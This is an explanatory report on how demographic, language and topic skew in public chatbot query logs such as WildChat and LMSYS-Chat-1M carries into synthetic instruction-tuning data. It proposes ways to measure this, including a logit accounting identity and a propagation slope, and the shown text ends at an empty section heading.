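# How bias in real user queries carries into synthetic instruction data, and how audits can detect it

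## How real user queries become synthetic training data

Synthetic instruction data are example requests and responses that a language model writes for use in training. Many of these datasets start from queries that real people typed to a chatbot. Those people, their languages and the subjects they ask about are not representative of everyone who will use the trained model. Researchers who study bias in synthetic data ask whether this imbalance carries over into the generated queries and the trained model, whether it grows or shrinks in the process, and how an outsider could detect it. The answers depend largely on what a developer's pipeline does with the real queries, and pipelines differ a good deal.

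### Instruction tuning

A language model that has only been trained on web pages, books and code continues text, so it may well follow a question with a second question. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of a request and a good response. For example, the request might be "Turn this into a polite email to my landlord: heating broken since Monday, two small kids", and the response a short email that reports the fault, mentions the children and asks for a repair date. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the response, given the request and the words before it. After many thousands of pairs, the model can also answer requests that were not in the set.

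In *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), instruction tuning raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 119 language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. The score measures how much the word sequences in an answer overlap with those in a reference answer. GPT-3 scored low before tuning mostly because it produced irrelevant or repetitive text and ran on without stopping.

People can be paid to write requests, but this is slow, and Wang and colleagues complained that people mostly write the popular kinds of task. *WizardLM* (2023) made a similar complaint about difficulty: annotators tire, few of them are experts, and their requests tend to be easy. The early case for synthetic requests was therefore partly about variety and partly about price. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 request-response pairs for less than $500, or under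 a cent each.

Real users' queries are the obvious alternative, since they show what people want from a chatbot. But they also contain things people would rather not publish, and the companies that run the big chatbots hold most of them. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that even developers who release a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, typically keep its tuning data private. Outside developers therefore have to start with a small public set of real queries and expand it with synthetic ones.

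### Four stages, and one query about a tax form

The stretching has four stages: collecting queries, selecting and describing them, generating new ones, and filtering the result.

Collecting real queries requires a query log, a stored record of what users typed. WildChat is the public log that open developers use most in the recent examples below. Its creators offered free access to a chatbot, and visitors clicked to agree that "my data may be published or shared", according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The first release holds more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, but they are not a representative sample of ChatGPT use. Privacy concerns remained despite users' consent, and the creators took steps to scrub additional information from the logs after other researchers alerted them to it.

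In the second stage, the developer removes duplicates, spam and unwanted languages, then picks the queries to build on, called seed queries. Some developers also have a model write a short description of each seed, called metadata: the task, the skills it requires, and who might be asking and why. A language model, called the generator, then writes new requests, and the same model or another one answers them. Finally, a filter removes near-copies, broken requests and poor answers. Filters can be crude. One rule in *WizardLM* discarded a request if the model's answer contained "sorry" and was shorter than 80 words, on the assumption that the model was having trouble answering it.

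Suppose the seed query is "I have two jobs. How do I fill in step 2 of my W-4?" The W-4 tells a US employer how much income tax to withhold from an employee's pay. The query's metadata might list the task (explain a form), the skills (US tax rules and arithmetic), the user (an employee with a second job), and the motive (avoiding a bill at the end of the year). Here are ten made-up requests that a generator could write from it.

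| Use of the seed | Synthetic request |
|---|---|
| Example in the prompt | What documents do I need to renew my passport? |
| Example in the prompt | Write a short email asking payroll to correct my address. |
| Example in the prompt | What's the difference between a debit card and a credit card? |
| Rewriting: add a constraint | I have two jobs. How do I fill in step 2 of my W-4 without either employer learning what the other pays me? |
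| Rewriting: make it concrete | I earn $42,000 at a clinic and $11,000 tending bar. How do I fill in step 2 of my W-4? |
| Rewriting: go deeper | I have two jobs. How does what I enter in step 2 of my W-4 change what I owe in April? |
| Rewriting: something rarer in the same domain | How does a minister apply for exemption from US self-employment tax? |
| Metadata | I just started a second job at a warehouse. Will I owe the IRS money next spring? |
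| Metadata | My wife and I both work. Which of us should claim the kids on the W-4? |
| Metadata | I deliver food on weekends on top of my salary. How much should I set aside for federal tax? |

Seven of the ten requests are about US tax, and none of the ten would help someone file a return in Lagos or Lima. These requests are invented, so they aren't evidence of what real generators do and only show where a skew could carry over. A developer can also keep the seed request word for word and have a model write only a new response.

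### The methods of 2022 and 2023

The first widely copied pipeline used no user queries. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand with their labmates at the University of Washington. Their program then prompted GPT-3 to write more tasks, giving it eight examples at a time, six from the hand-written set and two from the model's earlier output. GPT-3 also wrote the answer to each new task and any input the task needed. A new instruction joined the pool only if its overlap with every instruction already there was below 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical. The process ended with 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task, but the task, input and answer were all valid in only 54%.

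For classification tasks, GPT-3 tended to write inputs that all belonged to one category. When asked for sentences to practise spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical ones. To counter this bias, the researchers had the model choose a category first and then write an input to fit it. A developer who looked only at the seeds would not have seen the bias directly, because it appeared in the inputs GPT-3 generated.

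Taori and colleagues used the same 175 tasks, a stronger OpenAI model and a simpler version of the loop to produce Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. *WizardLM* then started from those pairs. Its method, Evol-Instruct, applies one of six operations, chosen at random, to each request. Five make the request harder by adding a constraint, deepening it, making it more concrete, demanding more steps of reasoning, or attaching complicated input such as a block of data. For most of these, the prompt allows only 10 to 20 extra words per round, to keep the set from filling up with overly complex requests. The sixth operation asks for a new request in the same domain, but a rarer one. Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions.

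A quarter of a million requests trace back to 175 tasks written by one university group, an average of more than 1,400 requests per task. The models added plenty of new material along the way, but five of the six operations modify an existing request, and the sixth is instructed to stay within that request's domain. A subject missing from the seed tasks therefore has few ways to enter the data.

These pipelines and the models they trained are now obsolete, but developers still use parts of the pipelines. In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined Evol-Instruct with metadata. They pooled about 7 million existing instructions, some written by people and some by models, and had a language model tag each one with the knowledge and skills it required. An algorithm used the tags and measures of difficulty to choose some 1.2 million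 seeds, favouring rare tags and requests that call for several skills at once. After rewriting, filtering and a further round of questions aimed at the trained model's weaknesses, they had about 1.5 million new instructions. Metadata can also guide how new instructions are written. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a plausible document, user and motive behind each real query and used the results as patterns for a million new ones.

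### What open pipelines do now

Several recent developers who publish their recipes use real prompts more directly than the 2022 and 2023 methods did, often keeping the prompt and replacing the answer. For example, the recipe in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 4.6 million chat examples with prompts from two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS, and responses from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It also includes about 700,000 conversations in which one copy of GPT-OSS-120B played the user and another played the assistant.

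*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of pairing real prompts with synthetic answers. Its main tuning set has 300,000 single-turn conversations, 90% of them with prompts from WildChat, and a generator wrote new answers to every prompt to express a particular set of values. A comparison set uses the same prompts but keeps the answers from the source datasets. This design isolates the effect of the answers, but comparing the two sets could not reveal any skew in the prompts because both sets share it equally.

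WildChat supplied 302,406 of the roughly 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, or about one in seven, according to the breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). WildChat prompts were also used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces answers and a program or another model scores them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers selected prompts for that stage. They kept only English prompts, excluded mathematics and code from WildChat, and limited role-play, which was so common that one fictional character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 prompts. They capped each character at ten appearances. For the smaller of the two models, they also dropped prompts that it already handled well in more than 62.5% of attempts.

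The newest of these recipes was used for Beam, the first open-weight model from the US company Reflection AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes synthetic conversations that start with heavily filtered WildChat prompts, written by users up to August 2025. A model playing the user then continues each conversation, which runs for 1 to 32 turns in total. The team allowed at most three identical prompts per cluster of similar ones, and it removed any conversation with non-English text in the model's reasoning or answer because Beam is mainly for use in English. Conversations of this type make up 15% of the examples and 25% of the text in the tuning mix for one of the two intermediate models that Reflection merged into Beam. For reinforcement learning, the team added machine-written constraints, such as limits on length or format, to real WildChat requests. *WizardLM* used a similar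 method in 2023 with Alpaca's synthetic requests.

When a developer keeps real prompts word for word, the generator does not change the opening requests in the training set, so their mix matches that of the query log, except for prompts that selection and filtering removed. The generator can still bias the answers and, in Beam's case, everything the simulated user types after the first message.

### Generating without seed queries

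A developer can also create instruction data without user queries. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with web pages and had a model write the request that each page would answer. Who is represented then depends on who writes for the web rather than who uses chatbots.

Developers can also describe the dataset they want and let a model invent it, but variety tends to suffer. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) prompted several frontier models this way and measured how varied the results were as the requested size rose from 2,000 to 20,000 examples. Diversity fell by 15% for Claude Opus 5 and by 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and barely changed for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers work for Adaption, which sells a competing product, so their finding that it performed best deserves some caution, but the decline in diversity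 among the other models is plausible. In the samples they print for a medical dataset, two models from different companies both begin with a question about how doctors diagnose hypertension. Developers probably keep returning to real queries, even skewed ones, partly because thousands of people think of questions that a model on its own does not.

Xu and colleagues found the method that needs the least input. Chat models receive their input in a fixed template, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 chat models only the opening of this template, ending with that marker. Because language models continue text, the models wrote a request like one a user might type. The researchers then fed each request back to the model and collected its answer. They repeated this to produce 4 million instructions. In the set from the larger model, more than half of the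 requests were for information, and creative writing was the next most common category.

Because this method uses no seed queries, any skew in the requests toward certain people or subjects has to come from the model or from the developer's choices around it, such as filters or an opening instruction to produce only mathematics or only Chinese. Llama 3's chat versions were instruction-tuned on requests that Meta has not published. Xu and colleagues observed that the method works even on models tuned to predict only responses, not requests, and suggested, without testing it, that such models retain an "implicit memorization" of the requests they were tuned on. If this is right, and if the unpublished requests included real users' queries, then data generated from an empty template still carry a trace of those users, and no outsider can compare the output with the log it came from.

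## What it means for bias to propagate

Bias propagates when an imbalance in the seed queries causes a corresponding one in the synthetic data, or in a model trained on that data. Different seeds would then have changed the data or model in a corresponding way. Finding the same imbalance in the query log and the synthetic data doesn't establish this, because the generator may produce that imbalance whatever seeds it receives. Anyone testing for propagation has to decide which imbalance to look for and what would count as balance, and then change only the seeds.

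### Three kinds of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for several problems that can occur separately. Representation skew means that a group, language or subject makes up a larger or smaller share of the data than of the reference population, which is the set of people or uses the data are compared with. Association bias means that the data link a group with particular roles, traits or requests more than is warranted. A service gap means that a trained model gives one group of users worse answers than another. An auditor can look for skew and association bias in a dataset, but needs a trained model to find a service gap.

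If Canadians make up a tenth of the users of a tax assistant for the United States and Canada, but only 2% of the training requests concern Canadian tax, the data have a representation skew. Those requests may contain no stereotypes, and the model might still answer Canadians well because it was trained on plenty of Canadian tax guidance before instruction tuning.

Suppose instead that Canadians get their full tenth, but the generator writes nearly all questions about business expenses as a man and nearly all questions about child benefits as a woman. If real users of both sexes ask about both, this is association bias, even though men and women have equal shares of the data and the model serves them equally well. A service gap can also occur alone, when the shares are right and the requests are free of stereotypes, but the model that writes the responses makes more mistakes about Canadian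 rules. The trained model would then learn those mistakes.

The three often cause one another, but they need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, which fills a gap in the data and improves the detector. Her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable for jobs. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because the human ratings in those records favour men too.

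Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, point out that a model can make unfair predictions even after training on synthetic data that seem fair. Preventing this requires knowing where people will use the model, and the data's publisher may not know that.

### Choosing a reference population

In the tax example, the Canadians' tenth was given, but in practice somebody has to choose the standard. Calling a dataset "representative" doesn't specify which standard was used. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) found that people use the word for a proportionate match, broad coverage, inclusiveness and being typical, and concluded that it can rarely stand alone. For instruction data, the obvious candidates for the standard are the people who use chatbots now, the people who could use them, the speakers of each language,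 and equal shares for every group.

Whether a language counts as underrepresented can depend on the standard chosen. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models available for each language on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Igbo has far too few if models should be proportional to speakers, but it is equal to Breton if every language should have the same share. Among languages with at least one model, a language with ten times the speakers has on average only about twice as many models, so the actual distribution follows neither standard. These are counts of models rather than training requests, but the same ambiguity affects both.

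*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) expresses the choice as a single number, τ. Each language's weight is its number of speakers raised to the power τ, divided by the sum of these values for all languages. When τ is 1, languages count in proportion to their speakers, and when it is 0, they all count equally. For two languages with 100 million and 1 million speakers, the weights are 99% and 1% when τ is 1, 91% and 9% when it is 0.5, and 50% each when it is 0.

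Blasi and colleagues then ranked languages by how much the worldwide total would rise if the technology for each improved. Values of τ near 1 favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate values favoured languages with many speakers and poor technology, such as Amharic and Yoruba, and values near 0 favoured the languages of small communities, such as Warlpiri and North Sami. Developers can't determine the right τ by measurement, because it depends on how much one cares about languages as well as the people who speak them.

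A company running a product has good reasons to use its present users as the standard, since the model will receive their questions and those questions already exist. But a log that matches present users exactly still omits everyone without access. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Given two equally large populations, one from each group of countries, the poorer one would supply only 26% of the internet users. A log that matched those internet users perfectly would still be heavily skewed relative to all possible users.

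Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts AI use at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that adoption is also lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have few digital resources, even after adjusting for income and internet access. A comparison of countries can't prove that poor answers in these languages keep people away. But if they do, a developer who defines balance by the current mix of users is accepting an imbalance that poor service helped create.

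Pollsters have made a similar mistake. Chasalow and Levy cite the historian Sarah Igo, who suggests that early Gallup polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and poorer people, partly because these people didn't fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter.

What possible users would ask is a fairer standard, but it is harder to apply. A developer can count the people who are offline but has no sample of what they would ask, and their questions might change once they had access. Giving each language an equal share of requests avoids that problem but produces odd results. With some 7,000 languages in the world, English would get one request in 7,000.

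A better argument for giving small groups more than their proportional share comes from Suresh and Guttag. They note that a group making up 5% of the population may get a less reliable model even from a proportional sample, because the sample contains too few examples of it. Five percent of 1,000 requests is 50, but 5% of 300,000 is 15,000, so the argument supports a minimum number of examples more than equal shares. For a model offered to the general public, an audit should at least compare the data with both current and potential users, and report the two results separately.

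### Finding where a group's share falls

Once there is a reference population, simple accounting can follow a group through the pipeline. Let p be its share of the reference population, q its share of the query log, s its share of the seeds after selection, and r its share of the synthetic output. The odds of a share are the share divided by the remainder, so a share of 10% has odds of 10 to 90, or 0.111. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. For any four shares above 0% and below 100%:

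logit r − logit p = (logit q − logit p) + (logit s − logit q) + (logit r − logit s)

The equation always holds because the logit q and logit s terms cancel. It splits the total change into one part each for collecting the log, selecting seeds and generating the output, including any filtering. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the reference population, 4% of the log, 2% of the seeds and 1% of the output.

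| Stage | Share before | Share after | Odds multiplied by | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 10% | 4% | 0.375 | −0.981 |
| Selection | 4% | 2% | 0.490 | −0.714 |
| Generation and filtering | 2% | 1% | 0.495 | −0.703 |
| Whole pipeline | 10% | 1% | 0.091 | −2.398 |

Collection accounts for about 41% of the total change on the logit scale, and selection and generation for about 30% each. Suppose the log matches present users exactly, so the group makes up 4% of both, and the 10% is its share of possible users. If present users are the reference, the collection factor becomes 1 and the overall factor becomes 0.242, but the rows for selection and generation stay the same. A developer and a critic who disagree about the reference population can therefore still agree on what happened after the queries were logged.

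Medical researchers already use a single step of this calculation. In *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021) compared a group's odds in synthetic patient records with its odds in the real ones. Their measure, log disparity, comes from research on whether clinical trials enrol a representative mix of patients. They treated a factor below 0.9 as under-representation and one below 0.8 as severe. Black patients were severely under-represented in a synthetic copy of intensive care data. By the same thresholds, all three stages in the table show a severe loss.

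The accounting can't show that the seeds caused the loss in the output. Suppose the generator devotes 1% of its requests to this group whatever seeds it receives. The table would be the same, with a factor of 0.490 for selection, but raising the group's share of the seeds from 2% to 10% would not change its share of the output.

### Measuring propagation by changing the seeds

To test whether the seeds matter, a researcher can run the pipeline twice with the same generator, prompts and filters, changing only s, the group's share of the seeds. The propagation slope is the change in logit r divided by the change in logit s, where r is the group's share of the output. A slope of 1 means the pipeline copies the difference faithfully, so if the group's odds double in the seeds, they double in the output. A slope above 1 means the difference is amplified, a slope between 0 and 1 means it shrinks,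 and a slope of 0 means the seed share has no effect on the output share. The slope can also be negative, for example if a developer tells the generator to write about whatever the seeds lack and it overcompensates.

Suppose the group's share of the output is 1% when its share of the seeds is 2%, and 6% when its share of the seeds is 10%. The odds rise by a factor of 5.44 in the seeds and 6.32 in the output. The slope is log(6.32) / log(5.44), or about 1.09, which is a slight amplification. Two runs can't show whether the slope is the same at other shares, and with small samples a slope 0.09 above 1 could easily be due to chance.

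The group's share of the output is smaller than its share of the seeds in both runs, even though the slope is above 1. The slope measures how strongly the output responds to the seeds, so a generator can respond strongly and still underrepresent the group. Comparing both runs with the reference population separates inherited bias from generator-added bias. If the group makes up 10% of that population, the second run's seeds matched it, but the group's share of the output was still only 6%. That shortfall is generator-added and multiplies the group's odds by 0.574. The further fall from 6% to 1%, when the seeds contain 2% instead of 10%, is inherited and multiplies the odds by 0.158. The product of the two factors is 0.091, which matches the overall loss in the table.

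In this example, about three quarters of the loss on the logit scale is inherited. Balanced seeds would raise the group from 1% of the output to 6%, and closing the rest of the gap would require changing the generator, its instructions or the filters. There is reason to expect generators to add some loss in practice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that generative models over-represent the most common patterns in their training data, so synthetic text tends to lose rarer perspectives.

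The closest existing experiment used tabular data, not chatbot requests. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) varied the share of biased examples in the prompt while language models wrote synthetic records about criminal reoffending. As that share rose, classifiers trained on the records treated groups more unequally, while their accuracy scores stayed stable. This happened even when the prompt asked only for realistic samples and didn't tell the model to mirror the examples. Free-form requests may behave differently.

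Faithful copying is related to consistent calibration, a concept from *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022). A training method is consistently calibrated if the bias of the model's output stays close to that of its training data, whatever those data are. This is stricter than a slope of 1, because it also rules out a constant loss added by the generator. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of pictures of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the most likely label classifies every woman as a nurse, while one that samples labels at the rates in its training data classifies two thirds of them as nurses and so preserves the original share.

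This report constructs the accounting identity and the propagation slope, and neither is a standard measure for instruction data. The nearest established term is bias inheritance, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, define as the propagation and amplification of bias when developers fine-tune a model on potentially biased data. They measure it by varying the synthetic data's share of the training set from none to half and testing the resulting models. Their experiments measure how bias passes from synthetic data to the trained model, whereas the propagation slope measures the earlier step from seeds to synthetic data.

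The two terms also differ in which causes they cover. Under Li, Chen and colleagues' definition, a model can "inherit" a bias that the generator introduced. In one of their conditions, the prompts for synthetic biographies contained no gender cues, but training on the biographies still widened gaps in hiring recommendations. In this report's terms, that bias is generator-added.

### Three hard cases

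A dataset can contain stereotyped content even when its categories have equal shares. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) started with biographies spread evenly over 28 professions and had a small language model write synthetic versions in the same proportions. After one round of training on these, the model's accuracy at recognising professions differed more between men and women than after training on the human-written biographies. Balancing professions doesn't balance the sexes within each one, so the data could still contain a lot of association bias.

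Researchers can still use the slope in this case if they apply it to a narrower share. They can count women among the engineers rather than in the whole dataset, change that share in the seeds and see how it changes in the output. But they have to suspect the association beforehand, and there are far more possible pairings of groups and roles than anyone can test. Bhanot and colleagues found a related problem in synthetic data on sleep. The shares of most age groups were about right, but the daily patterns for people aged 75 and over were much less accurate than those for the young.

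It can also be unclear which associations are warranted. Suresh and Guttag note that women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and that Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women. A dataset in which women were 5% of CEOs would have described those companies correctly. Whether a dataset should match that share depends on its purpose, and a slope of 1 does not count in its favor if the original share was objectionable. The UK Statistics Authority also warns that removing bias from synthetic data makes them less faithful to the original.

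Some topics are rare for good reason. Few people need to know how a minister of religion applies for exemption from US self-employment tax. If one question in 100,000 concerns this, both among users and in the data, there is no skew, and giving the topic the same share as every other would be absurd. Even a large drop in share is not bias unless there is a reason the share should have been higher. For example, the Olmo 3 developers' cap on role-play characters removed most of the prompts about Natsuki. The accounting identity would show a steep loss, but it is hard to see who was wronged.

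Some rare questions matter a great deal, such as a parent asking about a child who has swallowed bleach. For such topics, the reference should weight uses by what is at stake as well as by how often they occur. Very rare topics are also hard to measure. If a topic accounts for one request in 100,000, a faithful set of 300,000 requests would contain three on average, but about 5% of such sets would contain none. The topic's share would then be zero, and the logit of zero is undefined.

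The hardest case is a group that can be identified only by its dialect. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya, a difference that a single label for "Swahili" would hide. Suppose an Indian user types "My passport is expiring, what all documents I need for renewal?" and the generator turns this into "What documents do I need to renew my passport?" This keeps the request but removes the dialect. The group's share of the data falls to zero if the group is defined by how people write, but it may not fall at all if the group is defined by what they need. An audit has to measure the two separately, because a model could cover everything Indian users ask about and still misread their phrasing.

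Measuring dialect requires human labels or a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of the requests in a dialect and wrongly flags 2% of other requests. In the earlier example, true seed shares of 2% and 10% would appear as 3.6% and 9.8%, and true output shares of 1% and 6% would appear as 2.8% and 6.7%. The measured slope would be about 0.85 instead of 1.09, so a generator that amplified the imbalance would seem to reduce it.

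## Who and what the query logs contain

The accounting in the previous section requires a group's share of the query log, which is unknown for most groups. The large public logs contain what people typed and an automatic guess at the language, and WildChat adds an approximate location. They don't record who the people were, so researchers have to infer that, starting with what drew people to each site.

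### How each log attracted its users

WildChat's users found its free chatbot on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so they were probably more technical than most ChatGPT users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* adds that the service required no account and had looser usage limits than ChatGPT. These terms might have appealed to people with little money, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to see how explicit the model would get.

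The locations are consistent with this. Judging by IP addresses, the United States accounts for 21.6% of the first release, Russia for 15.6% and China for 10.0%, although OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China. WildChat reports that 53% of turns, each a user message and its reply, are in English. It classifies 62% of the tasks in a sample of English conversations as assisting or creative writing.

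LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a free website where visitors can try out and compare models, including pairs of anonymous ones side by side. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations from April to August 2023 and reports that a public leaderboard kept visitors interested. Many of these visitors were testing models rather than getting something done. In a sample of English conversations, most questions concerned code and software, and three of the 20 topic clusters consisted of unsafe requests. *WildChat* reports that English makes up 78% of the log.

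ShareGPT was a browser extension that let people publish a ChatGPT conversation with one click. People presumably published conversations that had gone well or were funny, and kept their medical questions private. WildChat's creators reported that 92% of ShareGPT turns were in English. But Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023), in *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, found that just over 70% of 87,957 ShareGPT conversations were in English and about 6% were in Chinese, the next most common language.

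Part of the gap could come from counting turns in one case and conversations in the other, but that would explain all of it only if English conversations were four or five times as long as the rest, which seems unlikely. The two teams also used different language detectors and probably different copies of the data. Several versions circulate, and somebody may have removed non-English conversations from one of them, but this is a guess until someone runs the same detector on both copies. A developer who uses "ShareGPT" should therefore measure the languages in their own copy rather than rely on a published figure.

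A newer log, *ShareChat* (2025), gathers 142,808 conversations that people shared publicly from five chatbots. English accounts for 61.8% of them and Japanese for 18.0%, while no other language reaches 3%. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 73% of those in a filtered release that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined. Japanese is six times as common as Spanish, a higher ratio than worldwide chatbot use would suggest, so the language mix must depend a good deal on how the creators found shared links or on a Japanese habit of sharing them.

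### Heavy users and automated traffic

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. A language model labelled the subject of each conversation. The table gives some results for light users, those active on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Light users of Bing Copilot | Light users of WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
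| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Food and drink | 2.6% | 0.9% |

WildChat's users resembled the heaviest Copilot users more than the light ones in the subjects they chose. The resemblance is loose, because creative writing made up only about 6% of heavy Copilot users' conversations. The Copilot sample also covers only people who used the English interface. Even so, a developer who builds instruction data on WildChat starts with a lot of fiction and code and very few questions about what to cook or how to fix a tap.

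A small number of users also produce a disproportionate share of the log. WildChat-4.8M, a later release that runs to July 2025, has 2.6 million users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) reports that nearly 95% of them had only one conversation, while 837 had at least 100 conversations spread over at least 90 days. A random sample of 300 of these 837 users had 125,495 conversations in total. If the other 537 were similar, the 837 users made up 0.03% of all users and supplied about 7% of the log.

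Some of the queries come from computer programs. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of conversations in WildChat-4.8M were templated, meaning that at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. The most common template, with 200,698 copies, is an instruction to play a chatbot called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go, so somebody had apparently connected the free service to the group. Another, with 44,020 copies, is a request to generate synthetic data. A developer who uses prompts from this release as examples of what people want may therefore be copying prompts from another developer's data pipeline.

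A shared opening doesn't prove that a program sent the request. People copy popular prompts from one another, which may explain the second most common template, a request for descriptions for the image generator Midjourney. That template is also the only one of the top ten that isn't part of the huge traffic spikes after September 2024. WildChat's first release ends before those spikes, so it should contain much less automated traffic. LMSYS-Chat-1M probably contains some too, since Zheng and colleagues noticed two clusters full of near-identical requests and suspected that scripts had submitted them.

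### Counting people, conversations or turns

Because so few people produce so much of the text, a group's share depends on whether one counts conversations or users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that fiction accounts for 34% of the English conversations in WildChat's first release, but only 7.1% when each user contributes a single conversation. Two percent of the users who requested fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One of them returned over several days to a story about a time-travelling news editor called Meredith Lexington, changing details such as a scarf into a magical scarf and one school into another.

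The choice between counting conversations and counting turns matters less for English in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 conversations labeled English, 77.7% of the million, with 1,498,473 user turns. English conversations average 1.93 user turns, compared with about 2.0 for the whole log, so English makes up roughly 75% of turns. Nobody can calculate the share by person because the public release has no user identifier (*RAW*, 2026).

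An invented log of 100 users shows how far the three counts can diverge. Ten users write in Portuguese, and each has one conversation of six turns. Of the other 90, 88 have one conversation each and two have 100 each, and all of these conversations have two turns.

| Unit | Portuguese | Whole log | Portuguese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Conversations | 10 | 298 | 3.4% |
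| Turns | 60 | 636 | 9.4% |

If Portuguese speakers are 10% of the reference population, collecting this log leaves their share of users unchanged but multiplies their odds by 0.31 when the unit is conversations. Two enthusiasts caused the entire drop. A developer who takes the first prompt of each conversation as a seed is sampling conversations, so Portuguese speakers will supply 3.4% of the seeds. A developer who wants each person to count equally has to limit how many seeds a user can supply, which WildChat's hashed IP addresses allow only roughly and LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't allow at all.

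### How the logs compare with present use

Most of the conversations in the older logs date from 2023 and early 2024, and the population of chatbot users has changed since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Since July 2023, the number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia.

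By this standard, ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain far too much English. WildChat comes surprisingly close, with 47% of its turns in other languages, though this figure counts turns rather than users. Its mix of other languages is more likely to be the problem. A quarter of the log comes from Russia and China, and nothing in the collection method would favour speakers of Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

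OpenAI also finds that people with typically female names now account for most usage. OpenAI's earlier update, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), reports that users under 35 still sent the largest share of messages, but that older users' share was growing. None of the three older logs records gender or age, so nobody can say how much their users differ from current users in either.

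*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives figures by country and task for use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In August 2025, the United States accounted for 21.6% of use, the same share as in WildChat. India (7.2%) and Brazil (3.7%) came next, whereas in WildChat it was Russia and China. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36% of Claude use worldwide.

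In the newer January 2026 edition, Anthropic reports that ten of more than 3,000 kinds of work task accounted for 24% of the conversations. The leading countries by use were the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea. India ranks high because of its large population. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026) reports that in the March edition, India ranked 98th of 116 countries relative to population, with 0.28 times the expected use.

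Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations for the newest edition, from June, often enough to show how use varies by the hour. According to a Chinese news report on that edition, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), personal use makes up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends. The days on which a developer collects queries can therefore change the mix.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as skewed toward casual use. This and Hicke and Tomlinson's seemingly opposite finding could both be right, because WildChat looks serious compared with Bing Copilot, where people mostly looked up simple facts, and casual compared with Claude, where more than a third of use is computer work. Each company's users are also a biased sample, so these comparisons can't show what chatbot users in general want.

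### Four countries that the logs barely describe

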